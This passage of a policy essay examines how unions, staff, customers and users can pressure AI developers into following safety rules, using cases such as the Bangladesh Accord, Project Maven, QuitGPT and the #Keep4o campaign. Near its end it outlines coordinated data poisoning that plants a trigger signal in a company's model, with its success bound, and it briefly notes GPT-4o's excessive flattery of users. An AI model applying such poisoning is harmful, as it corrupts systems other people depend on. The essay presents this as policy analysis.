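- brands would make their suppliers carry out repairs by set deadlines, and would agree prices or financing that made the repairs affordable;
- brands would stop buying from a supplier that still refused after warnings;
- unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke these promises, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

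The engineers found tens of thousands of hazards, such as overloaded floors and missing fire doors. By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections when the original agreement ended in 2018. Dozens of factories that failed to make progress lost the business of every brand in the Accord. In 2016 the unions also took two brands to arbitration for not making suppliers meet deadlines. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

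The arrangement fits the five conditions closely. Factories depended on foreign orders, and the brands acted together, so a factory that lost one brand could not turn to another. Losing all the brands' orders usually cost more than the repairs. A factory that made the repairs could keep its customers, and the brands had promised to keep buying from Bangladesh for the first two years. The inspectors worked mainly from the national building code, so the brands' pressure supported a rule that the state already had.

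The government ran its own programme for about 1,500 factories that did not supply the Accord's brands or the members of a similar North American scheme. Those factories made repairs far more slowly. This suggests the threat of lost orders mattered, although those factories were often smaller and poorer, so they would probably have been slower anyway.

Despite the Accord's success, who should do the inspecting remained in dispute. A factory it had cut off went to court, and Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. After appeals, the Accord agreed to hand its work to a new national body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. The council kept many of the staff and inspection methods, but it gave a third of its board seats to factory owners, who had had no vote in running the Accord. Unions worried that inspections would weaken, and in 2021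 they and the brands signed a new international agreement that kept the brands' promises legally binding. Because the council is also private, the handover still left the state without an inspectorate able to replace it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has outside auditors too, but it binds only the companies that the auditors will check. The Bangladesh Accord bound the inspected factories' customers, who could withhold orders, and gave the unions a way to force them to do so. A similar agreement for AI would need large customers or cloud companies to promise, in an enforceable contract, to deal only with developers that pass inspection.

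### Do private concessions weaken the law?

A company that gives in to private pressure may remove the reason for a stricter law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), people who want regulation must first pay to organise and lobby for it. An industry can therefore improve its behaviour just enough that the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth the effort.

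Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollution law would be worth $100 million to residents, and that campaigning for it costs $40 million and has a 50% chance of success. The expected benefit is $50 million, so residents campaign, for an average net gain of $10 million. Now suppose the industry cleans up voluntarily, which gives residents a benefit of $30 million. The law would add only $70 million, so the expected benefit of campaigning falls to $35 million. That is less than the $40 million cost, so residents don't campaign. The industry avoids the law, and residents gain $30 million instead of an average of $10 million. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which is what we would expect if the companies feared regulation.

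In the model, this kind of deal can leave everybody better off. With AI safety, the public can lose more easily, because outsiders have trouble judging what a voluntary measure is worth and a developer can abandon it once the bill fails.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments in which they gave voters, activists and government officials information about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In an earlier working paper of the same title (2017), they reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined.

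This is a concern for AI because the White House Accord includes most of the leading American developers. An agreement with no legal penalties could persuade politicians that the industry is already dealing with the problem. However, the experiments measured how people responded to environmental programmes, not whether legislatures later dropped a bill.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler ran two studies on the kind of corporate changes that campaigners seek, such as cage-free eggs. They found that announcing a change could increase public support for a law requiring it, perhaps because it showed people that there was a problem to regulate, though the effect depended on people's political views. The lunch counter example is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the objection, since local concessions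 in 1960 and 1961 did not prevent a national law in 1964.

Campaigners' demands probably affect whether a boycott helps or hinders regulation. In the model by Egorov and Harstad, companies reform to avoid regulation, so a boycott that ends with a vague promise helps the company do that. If campaigners demand that a developer support a specific law, or obey one already in force, the concession is much less likely to replace the law. Legislators can also make voluntary promises binding, as SB 53 partly does by requiring developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

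### A legal limit on using gatekeepers

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court limited American regulators' ability to bypass the legislature by pressuring a company's insurers or bankers. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. Her department was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, had promoted to its members. Some of this insurance illegally covered intentional crimes. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo then told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider whether dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations. Lloyd's and other companies cut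 their ties with it.

All nine justices held that the NRA had a valid claim under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and punish real violations of insurance law, but they may not use their power over a company to make it punish others for their views. The Court was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the NRA's account was true. An appeals court later decided Vullo was personally immune from damages.

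The ruling does not stop a legislature from requiring every AI developer to have insurance or pass an audit. But it would matter if a regulator privately urged insurers to drop a developer that had campaigned against a safety bill, because the developer could argue that the regulator was punishing it for its opinions, even if it had also broken a safety rule. A published rule that names the violation and applies to every developer would be much easier to defend in court.

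## Technical staff: refusing to work

An AI developer's researchers and engineers can stop work on their own initiative, which avoids the free-speech problem in *Vullo* because that problem arises only when an official applies the pressure. They are also harder to replace than most of the developer's suppliers. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

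*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) opens with that remark and explains it through bargaining power, the ability to impose costs on the other side if it fails to agree, and to bear one's own. Scott Alexander also argued for organising on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in November 2026. The argument has four premises: few people can do frontier research, they can act together, a developer cannot replace them quickly, and enough of them want safety rules.

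### The case for staff power

Belfield cites estimates of the world's AI talent that range from about 22,000 to 300,000 people. Alexander focuses on a much smaller group of good researchers, whom he values at tens of millions of dollars each. If a dozen of them are worth $20 million each to their employer, losing them would cost it $240 million, 240 times the largest penalty for a violation of SB 53. This is only a rough estimate of the loss, since a company may also pay a researcher highly to keep them away from a rival.

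AI researchers can organise easily because their community is small. They attend the same conferences, and many belong to the same group chats. In April 2018, 50 of them pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres was working with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The boycott met the conditions for leverage unusually well because its demand was clear and easy for the university to grant.

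Replacing staff is slow for the industry as a whole, because a doctorate in machine learning takes years, but it can be much quicker for one rich company. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that several key employees of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up valued at $12 billion, went back to OpenAI within a week in January 2026. A developer that loses researchers over a safety rule could hire from weaker competitors in the same way, and the researchers who leave may strengthen a rival that is no more careful.

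There is little evidence for the fourth premise. Belfield reports a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. This suggests that AI staff act on their consciences more often than technology workers in general, but it doesn't show whether they would act in support of a safety rule.

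### Project Maven

The best-known success for AI staff came at Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and several resigned. In June Google said that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

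The signatories made up only about 4% of Google's staff, but the contract was small, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, so Google could give it up without losing much money. In Luders' terms, the concession cost was low and the disruption cost was rising, so Google accommodated the signatories.

The victory lasted less than seven years. Google had promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that promise from its website in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google has no right to veto how the government uses the models, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.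 Maven continued without Google, and the American military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the war with Iran (Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*).

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018. Google has also become more willing to punish protest. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract it shares with Amazon to supply cloud and AI services to Israel (The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026)).

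As early as 2018, two Google employees organising against a censored search engine for China identified another weakness of staff protests. They wrote that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A protest that stops one contract is not enough to enforce a safety rule, which a government has to do for years, through changes of staff and management.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

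OpenAI's staff were far more united. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, most of the directors left, and he still runs the company three years later.

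The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who signed, so they risked little by leaving. The board also knew exactly how to end the crisis. The employees had money at stake too, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

This is the clearest evidence that staff can overrule the people who legally control a developer, but it is poor evidence that they would do so for safety. The board belonged to a non-profit whose duty was to put its mission ahead of profit, and the staff overruled it to support the chief executive. Staff who wanted to enforce a safety rule would probably have to oppose their chief executive and risk the value of their shares, and they could not count on a large company to hire them all.

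### The staff letters of 2026

The Irish Times reported that by September 2026 some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* (The News International) covers a letter from February, and *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a petition at Meta. The largest letter about safety was "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories asked the American government to control the pace of AI development.

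| Letter | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | More than 200 staff at Google and OpenAI | Refuse the military uses that Anthropic had refused | Both companies signed contracts with the Pentagon |
| April | More than 600 staff at Google | Refuse classified military work | Google signed its contract |
| May | More than 1,600 staff at Meta | Stop recording employees' computer use to train AI | Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time |
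| "Pacing the Frontier" | 1,386 staff at several developers | Government action to pace AI development | Several chief executives endorsed the idea in September, after a public resignation |

Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers (in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). If they all stopped work, that would be about double the share needed in the invented example of the decision rule, where a developer facing an expected fine of $300 million gave in once a little over 4% of a group joined. But signing a letter to the government is weak evidence that someone would strike.

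Meta made a token concession and kept the programme, as Luders' model predicts when both costs are high. The company had little reason to fear mass resignations, since it was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to build an organisation that could call a strike. In a spring 2026 vote, 98% of those who took part backed a request for recognition of the Communication Workers Union, which would give it the right to bargain for its members' non-union colleagues too. Only employees who already belonged to the union took part, so the vote was narrower than many headlines suggested.

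The staff want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore the promise it dropped in 2025. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One employee told The National that the staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Existing products would keep running and earning money, but Google would fall behind its competitors.

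Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily in May and offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters reported. As of December 1, the official ballot had not yet taken place (Steinhorn 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The ballot covers about 1,200 people, and the organisers hope more than half will vote. Since the Employment Rights Act 2025, a union needs only a simple majority of those who vote (Nwaneke 2026, *Employment Rights Act 2025*). At a turnout of 50%, it could win with 301 votes, or about a quarter of those covered. That would be enough to open negotiations, but a research strike with the same support might not slow Gemini much.

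Most of the demands concern military customers rather than safety rules, but researchers could also use the right to refuse work if asked to train or release a model that has not undergone a required test.

### Resignations

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Employees at several companies urged their executives to pause. That week Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations.

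When Coxon resigned, Anthropic lost one researcher, a tiny direct cost. His influence came from persuasion and good timing. He resigned days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, when executives and politicians were already worried. By the end of October, Anthropic had voluntarily promised METR's staff "employee-like" access to its systems, but not to information about its models' design, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

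Two days after Coxon resigned, a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments", and she asked those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Of all these efforts, the coalition comes closest to what a government would need, because both sides in a dispute over a safety commitment know what would end it. Alexander suggests that staff could demand that, by a fixed date, developers bring in the independent evaluators they promised in September. But neither he nor The Irish Times gives the coalition's size or reports any concession it has won.

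Another resignation hurt the employer beyond the loss of one engineer's work. Sofia Liguori, who used AI to improve electricity grids at Google DeepMind, left in October over its military contracts (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also published her employment contract, which barred researchers for life from criticising DeepMind. Steinhorn writes that the company is now considering changing that clause for existing staff. Liguori thinks staff should have done more than petition. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

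### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been pressing for an agreement among developers not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read.

OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). In a longer statement on October 9, it said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), but did not say what the breach was.

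Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the researchers each describe a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, but that it had given her this access for recruiting and she had asked the company to remove it. All three told the Wall Street Journal that they had never shared confidential information outside the company. Alexander thinks the accusations now look false, but outsiders can't know for sure without OpenAI's evidence.

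Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals may deter others. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. This would hurt enforcement, because investigators like METR depend on staff who will explain what the records mean.

OpenAI had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, one of them from a safety team (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). When an employer says it dismissed someone for breaking confidentiality rules, outsiders can hardly tell whether the real reason was retaliation. A British tribunal is considering a similar dispute at the games company Rockstar, which sacked 31 union members in 2025. The company says the workers leaked details of unreleased games, while the workers say it fired them for organising (IBTimes UK's *Rockstar Staff to Vote on Union During GTA 6 Release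 Week*).

The case also suggests that the four premises may not all hold for the same people. To keep up with its rivals, a developer needs the researchers who make its models more capable. It can probably go longer without some of the people who check the models, and they may be the most likely to strike for a safety rule.

### Strikes under American and British law

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", which roughly means two or more employees acting together over their pay or conditions. They do not need a recognised union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-unionised workers whom an aluminium company had fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop.

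A strike over a safety demand can be protected if the demand concerns the staff's own working conditions. Alexander thinks demands about whistleblower protection, audits, the staffing of safety teams, and limits on AI research that would automate the researchers' jobs could qualify. He doubts that demands about the risk of a worldwide catastrophe would qualify, because a catastrophe would damage everything else at least as much as the workplace. A strike to make a developer file an incident report falls between these cases, and staff could not be confident that it would be protected.

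Even a protected strike has risks. An employer may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions, and then only has to offer the strikers their jobs back when suitable vacancies arise. The Act generally does not protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work but refuse some of their duties. A researcher who refuses to train one dangerous model but keeps working on other projects is therefore easier to dismiss than one who stops work completely.

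The Act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. Many senior researchers lead teams, so the law may not protect the people a developer would find hardest to replace. Alexander replies that scarcity protects top researchers better than the law does, since firing dozens of them would be ruinously expensive and make national news. This is plausible for a large group, but OpenAI accepted the loss and the publicity when it fired three.

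British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if there is a "trade dispute" between workers and their employer. The dispute must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals, discipline or the allocation of work. In 1977 a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning added that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse such work.

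DeepMind's staff are asking for a similar term, which could make a strike over it lawful. But in a later case Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding that the employer write the point into its contracts.

Union recognition would not solve this problem. DeepMind's management argues that it would have to bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday, and the compulsory recognition procedure does cover only pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, but courts rarely enforce such agreements. Most are binding "in honour only", so a union's last resort when the employer breaks one is industrial action (Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026)).

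### Whistleblower protection

Staff can help a government without stopping work, by telling it when their employer breaks a rule. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

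The protection in California's SB 53 is narrow. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a violation while doing other work has to rely on more general laws. It also protects only reports made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, which leaves out METR and the press. If OpenAI fired Korbak for the way he talked to METR, SB 53 would not protect those conversations, though it might protect warnings he gave his managers.

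Alexander warns that employees who complain internally and later blow the whistle are easy to identify, because the company already knows who was unhappy. Some companies also check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked. A state that wants early warnings therefore needs a channel that staff can use before they raise the matter at work.

### Data labellers and other contractors

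Developers also rely on many contractors, including data labellers, who write, rank and correct the examples from which models learn. By refusing to work, they can delay a training run that needs new data. But they usually have no knowledge of how to build the model to withhold, and most are much easier to replace than researchers. Specialists such as doctors or programmers, who write difficult examples in their own fields, have more power than those who do simple labelling.

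Contractors are also less able to benefit from joint action. American law protects concerted activity by employees, but not by independent contractors. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The protest helped end the company's practice of forcing such disputes into private arbitration, but only for full-time workers (Belfield).

### Shares, disagreement and automation

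Shares give staff a reason not to harm their employer. If a hypothetical researcher holds $5 million in shares and a strike cuts the company's value by the 4% she expects, the strike would cost her $200,000. If the company fired her, she could also lose any shares she had not yet earned outright. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year. Until then, their staff have a strong reason to avoid a public fight. Afterwards, staff who have sold their shares may find it easier to take the risk, since they can better afford to lose their jobs.

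Staff also disagree about what the danger is. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about human extinction than about military contracts, and that Anthropic's staff put unusual trust in their chief executive. Liguori thinks talk of "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. A union could unite these groups behind a demand for outside audits, which would help with both concerns, but many of their other demands would not overlap.

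Resignations reduce the share of staff who would strike, because the most worried people tend to leave. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers would strike for a safety rule. If 50 of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who would not strike, the share falls from 20% to 15%. OpenAI has lost safety staff in this way for years. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports one such departure, and David Robinson, a key figure in the company's safety systems team, left in September 2026, publicly attacking its optimism (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Each departure may win attention for a few days, but it permanently removes someone who might have joined a strike or told a regulator what was happening inside the company.

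Automation could end staff power altogether. Belfield assumed in 2020 that a developer could not keep going with a skeleton crew, but it could if AI systems can do most of the research. In the earlier example, if automation raised the share of the loss that the developer recovers from 40% to 80%, the private threat would fall from $120 million to $40 million. The developer would then refuse to comply, even though it would also face an expected fine of $300 million. Alexander thinks AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to organise before it does.

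The decline may not be steady. While AI systems still need human supervision, the few people who know how to supervise them could become harder to replace, and fewer of them would have to act together. Automation also weakens reporting less than it weakens striking, because an employee whose labour the developer no longer needs can still tell a regulator about a violation, as long as she is there to see it.

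## Individual users: cancelling subscriptions and withholding data

An individual user has less leverage than a researcher because there are few researchers and hundreds of millions of chatbot users. A developer can lose almost any one user without noticing.

Users can impose costs on a developer by cancelling subscriptions, which reduces revenue, or by withholding data. Anyone who uses a chatbot can withhold data by deleting old conversations, refusing to let the developer train on new ones, or switching to a competitor. Users can do this without reducing subscription revenue, either by opting out of training while still paying or by leaving a free plan. There is more evidence about lost revenue than about withheld data, though much of it comes from boycotts in other industries.

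### Why companies give in to boycotts

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied large American companies that faced boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Of 144 companies, 53 (about 37%) gave in, according to a university summary quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. At least one of five major newspapers had covered each boycott, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower.

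Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got more press coverage, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently declined. Whether a company's sales had already been falling made no significant difference. King concluded that boycotts work mainly by threatening a company's reputation. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," he said in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*. Many people keep buying out of habit, and some boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers.

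In a later study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), King examined how boycotts affected share prices. He compared each company's share price around the boycott's announcement with what the wider market's movements would predict. On average, the shares lost a little under half a percent more than expected. On each new day of coverage, every earlier article deepened the fall by about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Boycotts led by large organisations received over ten times as much follow-up coverage as those led by informal groups. Public demonstrations and celebrity support also brought more coverage.

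These results don't prove that lost sales are unimportant. The 2008 study examined whether sales had fallen before the boycott, and the 2011 study used share prices because King had no direct measure of lost revenue. He writes that the effect of a falling share price on concessions became negligible once he accounted for press coverage, but his table shows an estimated effect of 0.10 whether or not he accounts for it. The estimate only lost statistical significance, which is weak evidence that the effect disappeared.

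King also counted a company as having conceded if, within six months, it publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands. A government enforcing a safety rule also needs the company to keep its promise.

Some boycotts hurt sales. In 2003, Americans angry at France's opposition to the Iraq war boycotted French wine, and its sales fell by 26% at the boycott's peak, according to research that Institutional Investor describes. Wine drinkers could easily recognise a French bottle and buy wine from elsewhere. But publicity from a boycott can also bring in new customers. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* describes a company whose sales rose during a boycott because its supporters bought more, though the increase disappeared within weeks.

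### QuitGPT

The largest boycott of an AI developer so far is QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to leave ChatGPT. According to The News International's *ChatGPT or ‘QuitGPT’?* (2026), it began in early February 2026 over OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million in political donations and the immigration agency ICE's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. It grew much larger at the end of the month, when OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract hours after Anthropic refused similar terms.

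Organisers of the ChatGPT boycott claimed 2.5 million supporters in early March. That figure included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT, or only shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. By June the campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

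Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, provided more independent figures. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports them for ChatGPT, and The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash* reports them for Claude.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million, early March | Cancellations, pledges and shares claimed by QuitGPT | How many people left, or had ever paid |
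| 700,000, June | Pledges to cancel claimed by QuitGPT | How many people kept their pledge |
| Up 295% on February 28 | Deletions of the ChatGPT app, compared with the day before | How many people deleted it, and how many also cancelled |
| Down 13%, then 5% | New American downloads of ChatGPT on February 28 and March 1 | What existing users did |
| Up 37%, then 51% | American downloads of Claude on February 27 and 28 | Whether the new users left ChatGPT |

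A 295% rise means that nearly four times as many people deleted the ChatGPT app as on the previous day. By comparison, the daily change had averaged 9% over the past month. But without the number of deletions on a normal day, nobody can work out how many users OpenAI lost. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

OpenAI kept the contract but promised to change it. On March 2 Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said the company would add a ban on using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not get access without a further change to the contract (SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal*).

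This fits King's findings quite well. The boycott targeted one famous company and drew heavy press coverage and a protest outside its headquarters, and the company made a partial concession within days. But OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff, some of whom had signed the February letter against military uses. No published study appears to separate the effect of the boycott from these other pressures. The 295% figure is also hard to interpret, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran on the same day, and some people may have deleted the app in anger at the war rather than at the contract's terms.

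The boycott did not stop OpenAI from growing. In June, ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach one billion monthly users, according to Sensor Tower (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to show in these totals.

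If half of the 700,000 people who pledged to cancel had been paying $20 a month and stayed away for a year, OpenAI would lose roughly $84 million, or about 0.2% of $40 billion. That is 84 times California's maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, but much less than the likely cost of delaying an important model.

QuitGPT also gave OpenAI little reason to think that a concession would end the boycott. Its website said it wanted to "push OpenAI over the edge" and make an example of ChatGPT, so that other chief executives would "think twice before they get in bed with Trump". In the decision rule, q, the chance that the cost ends if the developer complies, was close to zero. Such a campaign might deter other companies, but it gives its target little reason to change. QuitGPT also recommended Gemini as an alternative, but Google signed its own Pentagon deal in April, so subscribers who had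 switched to Gemini in protest were then paying another military supplier.

The campaign was still active in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) linked the attention the campaign was getting to OpenAI's plans to go public. King's share-price results would become more relevant if OpenAI did so, because a privately owned company can ignore a week of bad press more easily than one whose shares trade every day.

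### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users had already made OpenAI reverse a decision in August 2025, but over a much narrower demand. On August 7, the company made its new GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many people had grown used to GPT-4o's warm, chatty style since its release in May 2024. Within hours, thousands were demanding its return online, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users.

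The demand met several of the five conditions. OpenAI knew what would satisfy the protesters and could provide it cheaply because it still had the model. Restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers also gave free users who missed the model a reason to start paying.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days that August. About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person had used it as a "partner in my creative business" and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative, or cold and argumentative. Many subscribers objected mainly to losing the choice of model. "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," one wrote. The sample is small and covers only people who posted publicly, so it can't show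 what most users thought.

OpenAI had safety reasons for moving people away from GPT-4o. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that made the model flatter users excessively. It later said GPT-5 was better at avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". But safety was only part of the case for GPT-5, which OpenAI also promoted as its most advanced model.

The dispute continued after OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In October Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health. He promised a new version that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts.

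On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the campaign from August 2025 to the end of March 2026 and describes no second reversal. One reason may be that users had some warning this time, and those who minded most had already had six months to try the alternatives. OpenAI may also have expected to lose few subscribers.

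Wu collected 61,846 public posts and used a language model to sort them into categories. Besides asking for the model back, people discussed how its behaviour had changed, whether the newer models were adequate replacements, and how OpenAI made such decisions, so it would be unfair to describe these users as campaigning against safety. Somebody who has built months of work around one model has a reasonable complaint if it disappears overnight. Users may also notice problems that a developer's tests miss. A safety rule could meet some of their concerns by requiring notice, a transition period, and a clear message whenever the chatbot switches models.

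Even so, the campaign shows how users can make a safety rule more expensive to obey. Suppose a rule required a developer to withdraw a popular model, and 200,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would leave in response. Complying would cost the developer an extra $48 million a year in lost revenue. A government that hopes for users' support should expect them to oppose a rule that changes something they like.

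### Withholding data

Users can also threaten a developer's supply of data. *Data Leverage*, a 2021 paper by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, describes three ways for the public to do this. In a "data strike", people withhold their data or delete what a company already holds. In "data poisoning", they give a company misleading data. In "conscious data contribution", they give their data to a competitor.

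In 2019, Vincent and colleagues simulated data strikes using a large collection of film ratings. They removed some users' ratings, retrained a film recommendation system, and measured how much worse it became. Large strikes could make the recommendations noticeably worse, but small ones had little effect because the system could still learn most of what it needed from the remaining users' ratings.

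Giving data to a competitor looked more powerful. In another simulation, Vincent and Brent Hecht found that if 20% of users gave their data to a small competitor, that competitor could in some cases get 80% of the way to the larger company's best performance.

Both results follow from diminishing returns, since the first data a system receives improve it much more than the last. If a system's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the amount of training data, losing 20% of the data would raise the error rate by only 2.3%, and losing half would raise it by about 7%. A competitor with almost no data would gain far more from that same 20% than the large company would lose.

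Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied a different strategy in their 2023 paper *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their model, members of a group don't withhold their data. They alter it in a coordinated way, so that a company's system learns to respond as they want whenever it meets a particular signal. If the system learns perfectly from the data it receives, the group's success rate is at least

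1 − ξ(1 − α)/α,

where α is the group's share of the data and ξ is how often the signal appears in everybody else's data. (This is a simplified, worst-case version of their result.)

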